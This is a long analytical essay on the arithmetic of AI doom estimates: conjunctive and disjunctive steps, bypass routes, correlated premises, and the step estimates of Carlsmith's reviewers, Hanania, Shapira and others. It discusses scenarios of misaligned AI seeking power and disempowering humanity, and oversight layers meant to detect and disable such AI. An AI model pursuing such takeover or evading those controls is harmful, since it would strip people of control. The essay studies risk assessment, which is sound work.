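Here p₁ is the probability that people develop transformative AI (AI powerful enough to reshape the economy), and p₂ is the probability that AI then takes over. The remaining two terms cover the two ways a takeover can end in doom. A further step leading to doom happens with probability p₃, and if that step does not happen, doom still follows with probability p₄. People come through a takeover safely only if the AI is both well aligned and corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction.

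In this model, p₄ is the b for the step with probability p₃. If p₄ is 80 per cent and the total is 95 per cent, p₃ could be as low as 75 per cent, but only if transformative AI is certain to arrive and certain to take over, because the model has no bypass for either event. If each of those events has a probability of 98 per cent, p₃ has to rise to about 95 per cent.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) include another kind of bypass, an existential outcome that doesn't pass through a civilisation-scale catastrophe, such as a gradual and permanent loss of human influence. They give this kind of outcome its own term in the total probability and note that leaving the term out assumes it is zero. A critic who only multiplies a list of steps makes the same assumption. They also point out that human misuse can begin with an AI that follows its instructions accurately,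 which bypasses any step that requires the AI to be misaligned. They don't estimate the probability of any of these routes, so their framework shows only that b has to be considered.

Some steps are interchangeable, so the outcome needs only one of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a refinement of Suppes's theorem for such cases, due to Ernest Adams and colleagues. In its example, a conclusion needs one premise with 9 per cent doubt and either of two others with 18 per cent doubt each. If all three were needed, the doubt about the conclusion could reach 45 per cent. Since either of the last two will do, the refinement counts half the doubt about each, which lowers the maximum to 27 per cent. Adding a fourth premise with 36 per cent doubt does not change this maximum if the conclusion doesn't need that premise. A critic who counted all four in full would overstate the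 maximum as 82 per cent.

A high b is itself a confident claim. If the step is that alignment fails, a high estimator who sets b at 80 per cent is claiming that catastrophe is 80 per cent likely even if alignment succeeds. If the only bypass route were people using an obedient AI for mass murder, someone would have to want this, obtain the AI, and overcome everyone else's defences. Three equally likely steps would need about 93 per cent each to give 80 per cent together, so the high estimator would have moved some of the near-certainty to the steps of the bypass route.

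The high estimator has a stronger case if there are several bypass routes. Suppose there are three, and each has a 40 per cent chance of causing catastrophe if the others have not. The chance that humanity escapes all three is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 22 per cent, so b is 78 per cent. The high estimator can then be fairly sure of catastrophe without thinking any single route likely. Because survival requires all three routes to fail, an optimist who argues that b is low has to explain why each is improbable. The high estimator still has to defend the 40 per cent figures, including the assumption that the failure of one route does little to lower the chance of catastrophe from the next.

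### Steps with a common cause

One commenter on *against if anyone builds it everyone dies* rejected Adelstein's calculation that 90 per cent at each of five stages gives 59 per cent overall. The commenter expected mistakes in the five predictions to be correlated, and asked why Adelstein combined them as if they were independent. An example with six required steps shows that correlation can change the total a great deal.

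Suppose all six steps depend on whether competition between AI developers is too fierce for anyone to slow down. A forecaster thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that it is, and that each step then has a 99 per cent chance of happening, independently of the others. If competition is milder, each has only a 50 per cent chance. Before she learns anything, the probability of any one step is

(0.70 × 0.99) + (0.30 × 0.50) = 84.3 per cent

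If she multiplied 84.3 per cent by itself six times, as though the steps were independent, she would get 36 per cent. To get the correct total, she has to work out the probability of all six in each case:

(0.70 × 0.99⁶) + (0.30 × 0.50⁶) = 66.4 per cent

The correct answer is almost twice as high. She can also reach it by multiplying step probabilities, if she updates after each step. Each step that happens is evidence of fierce competition, so it should raise her estimate for the next one.

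| Step | Probability of fierce competition before this step | Probability of this step, given the earlier ones | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| 2 | 82% | 90.3% | 76.1% |
| 3 | 90% | 94.2% | 71.7% |
| 4 | 95% | 96.4% | 69.1% |
| 5 | 97% | 97.7% | 67.5% |
| 6 | 99% | 98.3% | 66.4% |

The later probabilities are not overconfident, even though they look very high. A forecaster who kept all six near 84 per cent would make the mistake Yudkowsky warns about.

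The total is still only 66 per cent, because the forecaster is only 70 per cent sure of the common cause, fierce competition. Even if she were certain that all six steps would happen under fierce competition, the total would rise only to 70 per cent. To reach 95 per cent, she could raise each step under fierce competition to 99.5 per cent and her confidence that competition is fierce to 98 per cent. Correlation lets her replace several doubts with one, but a very high total still requires her to be nearly certain about the common cause.

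This also partly answers the commenter. Multiplication requires independence only if the forecaster estimates the probability of each step without regard to the others. Adelstein's own probabilities are conditional, and if the 90 per cent figures are too, the answer is 59 per cent however strongly the stages are correlated. Sienicki and Sienicki multiply the probability of a catastrophe by the probability of an existential outcome given that catastrophe, and point out that this doesn't assume independence. They also define the chances of avoiding extinction, permanent collapse and permanent disempowerment, each given the catastrophe. Those three can't be multiplied without assuming independence, because none of them is conditional on humanity avoiding the other two outcomes.

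The commenter would be right if the five 90s were not fully conditional. For example, someone might think the true figure is equally likely to be 99 per cent at every stage or 81 per cent at every stage. The average at each stage is 90 per cent, but the total is about 65 per cent, because the high case gives 95 per cent and the low case gives 35. The correct conditional probabilities would start at 90 per cent and then rise. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* warns of a similar mistake in chains of machine reasoning, where a success rate measured on standalone problems may not hold for problems that earlier stages produce.

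The steps can also share a common cause because they all depend on whether a person's whole picture of AI is correct. Suppose someone's picture implies a 99 per cent chance of catastrophe, but they give a 10 per cent chance that a rival picture is right, and the rival implies only 20 per cent. Their overall estimate should be about 91 per cent. To stay at 95 per cent, they have to be about 95 per cent sure that their own picture is right. Each step may seem almost inevitable within that picture, but they still have to estimate how likely the picture is to be wrong.

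Adelstein makes a related point about low estimates. If someone whose estimate is 1 per cent comes to think there is a 90 per cent chance that 1 per cent is right, an 8 per cent chance that zero is right and a 2 per cent chance that 30 per cent is right, their estimate should rise to 1.5 per cent. A small chance that the pessimists are right therefore raises a very low estimate by a large proportion. Similarly, a small chance that the optimists are right can account for most of the chance of avoiding doom that a very high estimate allows.

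### What a commitment leaves open

If catastrophe requires all of five steps, someone who puts its chance at 95 per cent has to give the steps an average probability of about 99 per cent. Someone who puts it at 2 per cent can give each step 46 per cent, and so need not be confident about any of them. If there are instead six separate routes, each sufficient by itself, the person at 2 per cent can give each route only about a 0.3 per cent chance of leading to catastrophe when the others have failed. Whether optimists or pessimists need near-certainty therefore depends on how many steps are required and how many routes bypass them.

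Someone who gives a total of 95 per cent over six required steps must assign an average of 99.1 per cent to each. If they reject one of those probabilities and can't identify a likely enough route around that step, they have to lower the total.

But an average of 99.1 per cent can be sensible. A passenger boarding a scheduled airliner is more than 99 per cent sure of arriving alive. That requires even greater confidence in each of several things, such as that the wings will stay on, that the pilots will be able to fly and that the plane will not hit another one. The passenger's confidence is justified because a long record of safe flights supports the overall estimate and engineers understand most of the conditions it depends on.

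Adelstein's case against Yudkowsky and Soares therefore needs a second claim, which he makes in his conclusion. He writes that the evidence is nowhere near good enough for the near-certainty their position requires, and he says the same of people who are sure that AI poses no such danger. This is a judgement about what people know about AI, and he has to defend it at each step.

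## Listing the steps that are really required

The arithmetic behind the counter-charge applies only to steps that doom requires. A critic who includes an optional step, or counts the same doubt twice, will make someone with a high estimate seem to need more certainty than they do. Several writers have published lists of what the case for doom depends on. The lists have different flaws, but a few steps appear in all of them.

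### The Doom Train

Liron Shapira, who hosts debates about AI risk, has one of the longest lists. In Shapira's *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, he and a guest work through what he calls the Doom Train. Passengers who do not expect doom must get off somewhere, by accepting at least one of eleven claims:

1. Artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or beats people at nearly all mental work) isn't coming soon.
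2. AI can't go far beyond human intelligence.
3. AI won't be a physical threat.
4. Intelligence brings moral goodness.
5. Developers have a safe process for building AI.
6. AI's abilities will rise at a manageable pace.
7. AI won't try to conquer the universe.
8. People can work out how to align a superintelligence.
9. Once they have done so, there will be peace.
10. A misaligned superintelligence will spare humanity.
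11. Belief in AI doom rests on bad reasoning.

The claims in a list of exits can overlap without doing any harm, because a passenger needs only one exit. The overlaps become a problem when someone gives each claim a probability and multiplies the probabilities together. If doom required all eleven claims to be false, a person who put the probability of doom at 95 per cent would have to be 99.5 per cent sure, on average, that each one was false. Shapira's *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)* puts the probability of doom at 50 per cent, for which the average would be 93.9 per cent.

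To check whether a step is required, a critic can suppose that it fails and look for a catastrophe that could still happen. For example, AI might never go far beyond human intelligence. *AI Survival Stories*, a philosophy paper by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes millions of human-level AIs controlling much of the economy and many weapons systems, and argues that competition between them and humans could end in destruction. So a catastrophe doesn't require an AI far more intelligent than any human, unless the claim is specifically about superintelligence. General AI has to arrive early only if the claim sets a deadline for the catastrophe. The reasoning of people who predict doom doesn't have to be good either, because people can believe something true for bad reasons.

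The claim about peace matters only if people have solved alignment. Suppose someone gives alignment an 80 per cent chance of failing, expects doom if it does, and sees a 20 per cent chance of disaster even if it succeeds, perhaps because a dictator controls the AI. Disaster after successful alignment is a bypass route, so the total is 0.80 + (0.20 × 0.20), or 84 per cent. Treating both failures as required steps would wrongly give 0.80 × 0.20, or 16 per cent.

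Overlaps are easier to miss. If intelligence brings moral goodness, a highly intelligent AI presumably won't try to conquer the universe. Suppose a passenger gives the claim about goodness a 30 per cent chance, and thinks there is a 50 per cent chance overall that AI won't try to conquer anything, which already includes the 30. Multiplying 70 per cent by 50 per cent counts the chance that AI will be good twice, and gives a 35 per cent chance of attempted conquest instead of the 50 per cent the passenger believes. One student who put numbers on the stops left out the one about a manageable pace because it repeated the question of whether developers could catch a dangerous AI in time.

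### Hanania's eight arguments

In *AI Doomerism as Science Fiction*, the political commentator Richard Hanania multiplies probabilities across a list of this kind. He reasons that sceptics can be wrong about most of their arguments, because the case for doom fails if even one is right. He gives eight arguments, with probabilities that he says he made up.

| Reason to expect survival | Probability |
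|---|---|
| Extra intelligence brings sharply diminishing returns | 25% |
| Alignment turns out to be fairly trivial | 30% |
| AI seeks power only if someone programs it to | 25% |
| AI is benevolent | 10% |
| AI finds it useful to keep people around | 10% |
| AIs check and balance one another | 10% |
| AI research stagnates indefinitely | 35% |
| People have misunderstood what intelligence is | 35% |

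The chance that all eight are wrong is 12 per cent, so he gives the case for doom an 88 per cent chance of failing. He admits the division is arbitrary. He suspects that the argument about power-seeking is part of the one about alignment being trivial, and he calls the two arguments about the nature and value of intelligence "pretty close".

If those pairs overlap completely and we keep only the higher number from each, the chance that every remaining argument is wrong rises to 22 per cent. That almost doubles his estimate of doom, although he hasn't changed his mind about any of the arguments.

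Listing the various ways of solving alignment and giving each a probability should not change the overall estimate, unless doing so reveals something new. Hanania expects that it would make the case for doom look even weaker. But if he listed three ways, each would need about an 11 per cent chance of working, given that the others have failed, to match his original 30 per cent chance that alignment is trivial. If he gave each 15 per cent instead, the combined chance would rise to 39 per cent. Anyone who splits a step should therefore recombine the parts and compare the result with their estimate for the whole.

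His arguments, if true, would also reduce the risk by different amounts. Hanania himself says that AIs checking one another would bring dangers as well as opportunities. An AI that seeks power only when someone programs it to is still a threat if someone does. Neither argument guarantees survival, so the calculation overstates how much they reduce the risk.

Hanania then multiplies his 12 per cent by 60 per cent twice, once for the chance that a solution exists and once for the chance that it is politically achievable. The result, 4 per cent, is his probability of a catastrophe that people could have prevented. His p(doom) is still 12 per cent, because it also includes catastrophes that people could not have prevented.

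One reader replied that the method works equally well in reverse. Someone could list many ways for AI to kill everyone, give each a small probability, and conclude that at least one will almost certainly happen.

### Survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne also begin with ways humanity could survive, but they give four stories where Hanania gives eight arguments. In the first, science never produces AI powerful enough to threaten humanity. In the second, people permanently ban such AI. In the third, such AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity. In the fourth, people reliably detect and disable any AI whose goals wouldn't keep it from doing so. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne call this a Swiss cheese model, after a model of accident prevention in which each layer of safety has holes and an accident happens only if a hazard gets through every layer.

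They avoid double counting by estimating how likely each layer is to work if the earlier ones have failed. Similarly, a castaway who could be rescued by either of two companies should ask how likely the second is to send a boat if the first doesn't.

In *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe* (2025), a commentary on the paper, Dung praises this approach. Dung writes that people usually ask what someone must assume to conclude that AI will cause a catastrophe, while Cappelen and his co-authors ask what someone must assume to conclude that it won't. The calculation is the same either way, because doom requires all four layers to fail, but starting from survival changes who seems to owe an explanation. Cappelen and his co-authors openly aim to put this burden on sceptics, and argue that optimists would have to be "unreasonably confident" in their survival stories to rule out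 any significant risk.

On this list, however, the pessimist has to assume more extreme probabilities than the optimist. Someone who puts doom at 1 per cent can give each layer a 68 per cent chance of working when the earlier ones have failed, while someone who puts it at 95 per cent can give each layer an average chance of only 1.3 per cent. Sixty-eight per cent may well be too optimistic for a global ban or for alignment, and Cappelen and colleagues give reasons to think so, but it isn't close to certainty.

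If each of the four layers had a 50 per cent chance of failing, and the layers were independent, the chance of doom would be only about 6 per cent. In another commentary, *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) argues that someone with no idea how reliable the layers are should arrive at a higher figure than they might first expect, because of the structural relationships between the layers.

Dung mainly objects that the list omits a survival story in which there are many superintelligent AIs and the aligned ones restrain the rest. If the four original layers have a 95 per cent chance of all failing, and this fifth one then has a 20 per cent chance of working, the probability of doom falls to 76 per cent. In their reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept the fifth story and agree that their method gives an upper bound, but doubt that it is much too high. They argue that someone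 estimating whether a friend will come to a party can list illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter, and would find it bizarre if the friend stayed away for some other reason.

But people know why their friends miss parties because they have seen it happen many times, and nobody has seen humanity survive superintelligence. The total may also not be an upper bound, if some disasters can bypass a working layer. In the same reply, Cappelen and colleagues mention that the United States and China could fight a nuclear war over their race to build AI without ever building a powerful one. If this counts as doom caused by AI, then such doom can happen even if science never produces a dangerous system.

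### The shared core

*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, has the shortest list. Kraus asks how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman AI. The third question includes public alarm, regulation and the use of today's AI systems to make the next ones safer. That use of AI overlaps with the first question, where he says that perhaps the best reason for optimism is that AI could speed up alignment research. Someone who gave each question its own probability could easily count this possibility twice.

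The table sorts the entries in the four lists by the step each would prevent. A few placements are debatable. For example, diminishing returns to intelligence could stop anyone from building a dangerous AI, or could let people defeat one.

| Step towards doom | Doom Train | Hanania | Kraus | Survival stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People become able to build AI that could threaten humanity | No general AI soon; intelligence has a ceiling | Research stagnates; intelligence misunderstood | – | Science hits a barrier |
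| Warnings don't make them stop for good | – | – | What happens before superhuman AI? | Humanity bans it |
| Alignment fails | AI is good, has no wish to conquer, can be aligned or spares us | Alignment is trivial; AI seeks no power, is benevolent or keeps us around | How hard is alignment? | AI's goals prevent it |
| Humanity loses | No physical threat; safe process; manageable pace | Diminishing returns; AIs check each other | Would misaligned AI succeed? | People detect and disable it |

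A long list of reasons why doom might not happen can still leave out an important one. Shapira and Hanania give nineteen between them, and none is that people might decide not to build the AI that would cause it.

Someone who puts doom at 95 per cent must give these four steps an average of 98.7 per cent, compared with 99.5 per cent for the eleven stops. The first two steps can also be merged into "someone builds it". If the claim is that everyone dies, the list needs a further step, that the AI leaves no one alive. The book's thesis assumes the first two steps and most of the fourth, so almost all the doubt a reader can have about it concerns alignment and whether anyone is left alive.

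Even alignment failure is strictly required only for catastrophes in which AI acts against its makers' wishes. If misuse also counts, a very high estimate requires less certainty about alignment failure, and the bypass formula gives the level required.

### Writing survival as a conjunction

Nate Soares thinks lists like these have the wrong starting point. In his *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he observes that if a list has n steps, people who try to look reasonably uncertain about each one will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ. That is about 1.5 per cent for six steps and 12.5 per cent for three. Carlsmith's estimate of 5 per cent falls between them, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected the number of premises.

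Carlsmith also restated his case as a list of ways for things to go well, any one of which would be enough. Soares replied that this doesn't help, since giving each item a 50 per cent chance makes the chance of survival 87.5 per cent with three items and 98.4 per cent with six. He wanted a list of things that must all go right. As an example, he supposed that humanity will be alive in 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment is technically fairly easy, and researchers take alignment seriously and handle it competently. Someone trying to be modest might give these 50, 75 and 60 per cent, which multiply to a 22.5 per cent chance of survival. Soares said these weren't his own numbers.

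People can check their estimates by listing the requirements for survival as well as the requirements for doom. Someone who gives even chances to each of three requirements for doom gets a 12.5 per cent chance of doom, but if they also give even chances to each of three requirements for survival, they get 87.5 per cent. They can't believe both, so some of the steps must be optional or some of the numbers must be wrong.

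Carlsmith found the exercise helpful but denied that the two ways of writing the case are equally good. He thinks arguments have a "true conjunctiveness" that a good list should capture. His example is the prediction that next New Year's Day someone will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them, shortly after they win the lottery. That prediction requires several unlikely events, so multiplying their probabilities is not a fallacy. When a shared cause connects the steps, he would make that cause its own step. For example, if skill as a campaigner would carry Trump to the nomination, a forecaster should directly estimate how likely he was to have that skill.

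He applied the same standard to Soares's list. Humanity might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, and a research community that is not very competent might solve an easy version of the problem. The three conditions help, but survival does not require all of them, so 22.5 per cent is only a lower bound on the chance of survival. If people had a 20 per cent chance when at least one condition failed, survival would rise to 38 per cent, and doom would fall from 77.5 to 62 per cent.

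Carlsmith thought his own case had at least two separate parts (AI arrives, and everyone dies as a result) and probably three (AI arrives, alignment is a real problem, and people fail to solve it and die). He thought three was too few for anyone to accuse him of padding the list. Soares agreed that some arguments need many things to happen together and others don't, but maintained that survival is the outcome that does.

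Soares made the case at more length the following year, under his forum name. *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (So8res, 2022) describes most possible futures as ruin and survival as a "treacherous and narrow course". It lists well over a dozen things that must go right, such as researchers spotting every lethal problem in time and companies keeping their methods from leaking. Soares concedes that these trade off against each other, since a good enough technical solution might make up for poor coordination, and that they are correlated, because they depend on humanity's general competence. A longer list therefore can't push the probability of survival below the chance that he is wrong about that competence. Carlsmith advises making a shared cause its own step, so competence should replace many of the entries.

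Pessimists who forget these concessions commit the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse. In a fictional dialogue, a pessimist argues that perhaps two dozen things will change between the time when people can still correct an AI and the time when they can't, and that humanity is lost because not every solution will work on the first try. An optimist asks how this differs from the fallacy. If each of 24 independent steps has a 95 per cent chance of success, the chance that all of them succeed is only 29 per cent, and raising that to 90 per cent would take about 99.6 per cent for each step. The same reasoning would rule out image generators, which have to get hands, birds, composition and colour right all at once. They can be built because a system that learns one of these things has usually learned much of what it needs for the others.

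The pessimist calls this a stupid question and never answers it. One reader of the dialogue gave a better reply, which was to look at how the team handled earlier problems. People should be more confident about the later steps if the team prevented every earlier problem, and less confident if it noticed each one only after it had happened. The danger from two dozen changes could therefore be much higher or much lower than the result of the multiplication.

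A forecaster who reviewed Carlsmith's report made a more modest case for starting with survival. The reviewer wanted people to think about AI the way board-game players often think about a game, by asking which positions would leave them confident of winning. A lasting win would be a state in which nobody is likely to release a dangerous system later, perhaps because aligned AIs can police the others. Readers who only ask whether a particular AI will take over may forget how many developers will follow. If each of ten systems had a 5 per cent chance of causing disaster, given that the earlier ones had not, the total risk would be about 40 per cent.

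Carlsmith agreed that reaching such a state matters, but he thought that requiring a good future in general would bring in too many unrelated dangers. The reviewer's approach also fits the four steps in the table. It only requires that a ban, alignment or oversight keep working, whereas people who imagine a single confrontation may count a temporary success as survival.

### Knowing that the novice will lose

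A defender of holistic estimates may object that listing steps misses the point. Suppose someone who learned chess last week plays Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human. Nobody can predict which moves will beat the novice, and multiplying the probabilities of particular moves would give a number close to zero, yet the novice will certainly lose. If people can know the outcome of the game without knowing the moves, perhaps they can also know the outcome of the contest between humanity and superintelligence without knowing the steps.

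The particular moves are optional, because if the novice avoids one trap, the engine will find another. But the prediction still requires that the engine be stronger than the novice and play to win, and that the novice be unable to leave the game without losing. Each of these is almost certain, because the engine has a long record, its programmers built it to find winning moves, and the rules treat resignation as a loss. If there were a 20 per cent chance that someone had set the engine to lose on purpose, the novice's chance of losing could not be much above 80 per cent.

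The engine's strength has a fairly good counterpart in MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), which argues that an AI able to do science and engineering could quickly outperform humans in many ways, such as in speed or mathematical ability, and that any one of several advantages would be enough. Doubting one of them therefore does little to weaken the claim.

But chess rewards only good thinking, and both players start with the same pieces. Kraus points out that intelligence is not the same as power, because an AI would need laboratories, materials and time to turn its ideas into weapons. There might also be billions of other capable AI agents by then, some of them helping people. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people wouldn't know how to keep those agents on their side. Their answer makes humanity's defeat depend partly on alignment failing for the other agents too.

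The engine's aim of winning is harder to match. Kraus quotes the book's remark that Stockfish defends its pieces and lays traps, which is all that Yudkowsky and Soares mean by "wanting" to win. An AI could want something in this sense without wanting anything that requires defeating humanity. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) separates three easily confused claims: that power would help an AI reach its goals, that the AI would therefore seek some power, and that it would seek so much that humanity permanently lost control. Thorstad notes that money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Stockfish has no such competing concerns. The alignment step concerns whether a superintelligence would have any and whether they would be strong enough, and the chess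 game provides no evidence about either.

The analogy is weakest on the novice's inability to leave the game. People have not yet started to play and can refuse to, and they get to play weaker engines first. Kraus asks why Yudkowsky and Soares expect such a clean break between AIs weak enough to study safely and the first that could kill everyone. Without that break, people could keep improving their methods as they went. The book's thesis avoids part of this problem because it is conditional, but an unconditional p(doom) above 90 per cent has to include near-certainty that people will start the game and fail to stop it in time.

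In an online discussion, one defender of the book accepted that confidence has to come from establishing each claim in turn. He suggested to a sceptic that the case might consist of a large but finite set of claims, and that a person could think through each one and become fairly sure of the answer. He said that the full case would fill several books, and that no short version convinces everyone because readers doubt different parts. The sceptic worried that a community shared a strong belief in doom while telling outsiders that it depends on many subtle arguments, any of which might have a good counterargument.

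The defender relied heavily on the principle that whatever can happen eventually will, given enough chances, unless something stops it. He said the next task was to ask what might stop it, and how likely each way was to work. A lasting ban, successful alignment and effective oversight could each stop AI doom, so even with the principle, the defender still has to argue for three of the four steps.

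## What high estimators wrote when they filled in the steps

People with very high estimates of doom rarely put numbers on the steps. The best exception is a set of reviews of Carlsmith's draft report that Open Philanthropy requested. Carlsmith published the ten that reviewers had agreed to make public in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), then added one in 2022 and another in 2023. The questionnaire, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, asked for rough subjective probabilities, so the answers are at best considered guesses.

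Two of the twelve reviewers, Soares and Daniel Kokotajlo, were high estimators. Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation. A third reviewer, Eli Lifland, came fairly close. He is the forecaster who compared thinking about AI to looking for winning positions in a board game.

The table gives each person's percentages for Carlsmith's six premises, the product of those percentages, and the total they stated. All the totals are for catastrophe by 2070.

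| Reviewer | AI feasible | Strong incentives | Alignment hard | Serious failures | Humanity disempowered | Catastrophe | Product | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85 | 100 | 90 | 95 | 95 | 100 | 69 | over 77 |
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 44 | 65 |
| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 | 30 |
| Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 11 | 12 |
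| Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 | 9 |
| Carlsmith, for comparison | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 | 5 |
| Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | – | 2 | 2 |
| Anonymous engineer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 | 2 |
| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Anonymous computer scientist | over 99 | 50 | – | over 80 | far below 1 | far below 0.1 | – | under 0.001 |
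| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |

Soares and Kokotajlo are the only reviewers whose stated totals differ noticeably from the product of their step estimates. The others probably got their totals by multiplying, in which case we can't tell from those totals whether multiplying misled them.

Reviewers also read the premises differently, which may explain some of the spread in their estimates for the premise on incentives, which run from 20 to 100 per cent. In a later online discussion, a critic complained that Carlsmith had given only an 80 per cent chance that anyone would try to build agentic AI. Other participants pointed out that the premise is narrower, because it requires strong incentives to build systems with all three of the properties Carlsmith specified, and the critic accepted the correction. One of those participants put the premise at 90 to 95 per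 cent, since some other kind of AI might be more competitive by then.

### Soares's two sets of numbers

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares first estimated the three premises in the shorter version of Carlsmith's argument. He gave 85 per cent to dangerous AI becoming feasible by 2070, 95 per cent to alignment being much harder than building something that people would deploy anyway, and 95 per cent to the deployed systems then causing an existential catastrophe. These multiply to 77 per cent. He guessed that his numbers for all six premises would give a lower total, then chose them off the cuff, to the nearest five points, and got 69 per cent.

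The timing premise is 85 per cent in both versions, so the difference comes from the later premises. If dangerous AI becomes feasible by 2070, his three-step numbers imply a 90 per cent chance of catastrophe and his six-step numbers imply 81 per cent. The chance he gave to avoiding catastrophe nearly doubled, from about 10 per cent to 19 per cent, although he had learned nothing new about AI in between.

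Rounding could account for much of this. An answer of 95 per cent, rounded to the nearest five points, could mean anything from 92.5 to 97.5. If Soares rounded all his answers this way, the conditional total could be anywhere from about 86 to 95 per cent in the three-step version and from about 71 to 88 in the six-step version. The two ranges overlap slightly.

Soares said his real figure was higher than 77 per cent because he thought his probabilities for the later steps would rise if he reflected on them, and because he expected some catastrophes to happen without meeting all of Carlsmith's premises. When Carlsmith asked for examples, Soares mostly had in mind people accidentally deploying a misaligned system that didn't look attractive to deploy.

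His own timing estimate limits how much higher the figure can be. Accidental deployment still requires that someone has built the AI, so with 85 per cent on dangerous AI by 2070, his total for that date can't be much above 85. A total of 81 per cent would mean he was about 95 per cent sure of catastrophe if such AI arrives, and a total of 85 would mean he was certain. He later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but in 2021 he was close to certain of doom by 2070 only if somebody could build the AI by then. He also told Carlsmith that he would give humanity much better odds if such AI came after 2070.

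Soares wrote that most of humanity's chance of survival came from having more time than he expected. This is true of his three-step numbers, where timing accounts for 15 of the 23 points of doubt. In his six-step numbers, it accounts for 15 of 31, slightly less than half. The longer list therefore changed both his estimate of how likely survival was and his account of why humanity might survive.

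### Kokotajlo's gap

Kokotajlo's six numbers multiply to 44 per cent, but he put the total at 65 per cent. His first three (77, 90 and 75 per cent) multiply to 52 per cent, so even if he were certain of the last three, he could not reach 65 per cent without counting routes that bypass some of the steps.

Bypass routes could close the gap only if catastrophe happened in 38 per cent of the cases where at least one premise fails. But those cases include the 23 per cent chance that nobody can build such AI by 2070, and it is hard to see how power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe by then if nobody could build it. The remaining cases, in which the AI is feasible but a later premise fails, have a total probability of 33 per cent. Catastrophe would have to happen in 64 per cent of them to close the gap.

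The bypass routes would have to supply a third of Kokotajlo's total, whereas Carlsmith considered adding only a percentage point or two for them. Lifland's steps multiply to 30 per cent, which he gave as his total for Carlsmith's scenario, and he put the chance of any existential catastrophe involving AI at 35 to 40 per cent. If all of the extra risk comes from worlds where the AI is feasible, catastrophe happens in 14 to 29 per cent of the cases where a later premise fails. That range probably overstates how often power-seeking AI causes catastrophe through the bypass routes, because Lifland's wider figure also covers AI that doesn't seek power.

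Kokotajlo could instead have given the later steps higher numbers. With 77 per cent on timing and no bypass routes, the other five steps would have to average about 97 per cent to give a total of 65 per cent. His average 89 per cent. He could also have combined higher numbers with bypass routes. If those routes led to catastrophe in 20 per cent of the remaining cases, the five steps would need to average about 96 per cent.

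Kokotajlo's objections, as summarised in Carlsmith's collection, suggest he doubted his own estimates for the steps at least as much as he trusted the bypass routes. He worried about the multiple-stage fallacy and argued that people should defer at least a little to pessimists. He also thought much of the optimism about AI depends on warning shots, which might never come in a suitable form. If so, several of his premises share one cause, and he may have raised the probability of each too little after assuming the earlier ones.

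A critic can fairly say that Kokotajlo's overall estimate of 65 per cent doesn't fit his six step estimates without strong bypass routes, but that doesn't show which is wrong. Whether he should have lowered the overall estimate to about 44 per cent or been more certain of the steps depends on whether one trusts the steps or the overall judgement more.

### Where Soares and Carlsmith disagree

Soares's six numbers multiply to a probability about 13.4 times as high as Carlsmith's. Dividing Soares's number for each premise by Carlsmith's shows how much that premise contributes to the difference. For disempowerment, the ratio is 95 / 40, or about 2.4. The six ratios multiply to about 13.4.

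Shares of a difference have to add up, and these ratios multiply. Logarithms solve the problem because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

ln(13.4) = ln(ratio for premise 1) + … + ln(ratio for premise 6)

The left side is about 2.60, and the logarithm for disempowerment is 0.87, or 33 per cent of that. If both men gave the same number for a premise, the ratio would be 1 and its logarithm zero, so the premise would contribute nothing.

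| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares | Ratio | Share of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI feasible by 2070 | 65% | 85% | 1.31 | 10% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 100% | 1.25 | 9% |
| Alignment hard | 40% | 90% | 2.25 | 31% |
| Serious failures | 65% | 95% | 1.46 | 15% |
| Humanity disempowered | 40% | 95% | 2.38 | 33% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 1.05 | 2% |

The last three premises together account for half of the difference. They concern what happens once people have strong reasons to build such AI and alignment has proved hard. If Carlsmith had adopted only Soares's 90 per cent for the alignment premise, his total would have risen from 5 to about 12 per cent. Adopting Soares's estimate for disempowerment as well would have raised it to 27 per cent.

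The three-premise versions divide the difference similarly, with 9 per cent in timing, 35 in alignment and 55 in what follows. For the other two pessimists, Kokotajlo and Lifland, disempowerment is also the largest part of the difference from Carlsmith, and alignment is the next largest. Together these two premises make up between 65 and 75 per cent of the difference for each of the three pessimists.

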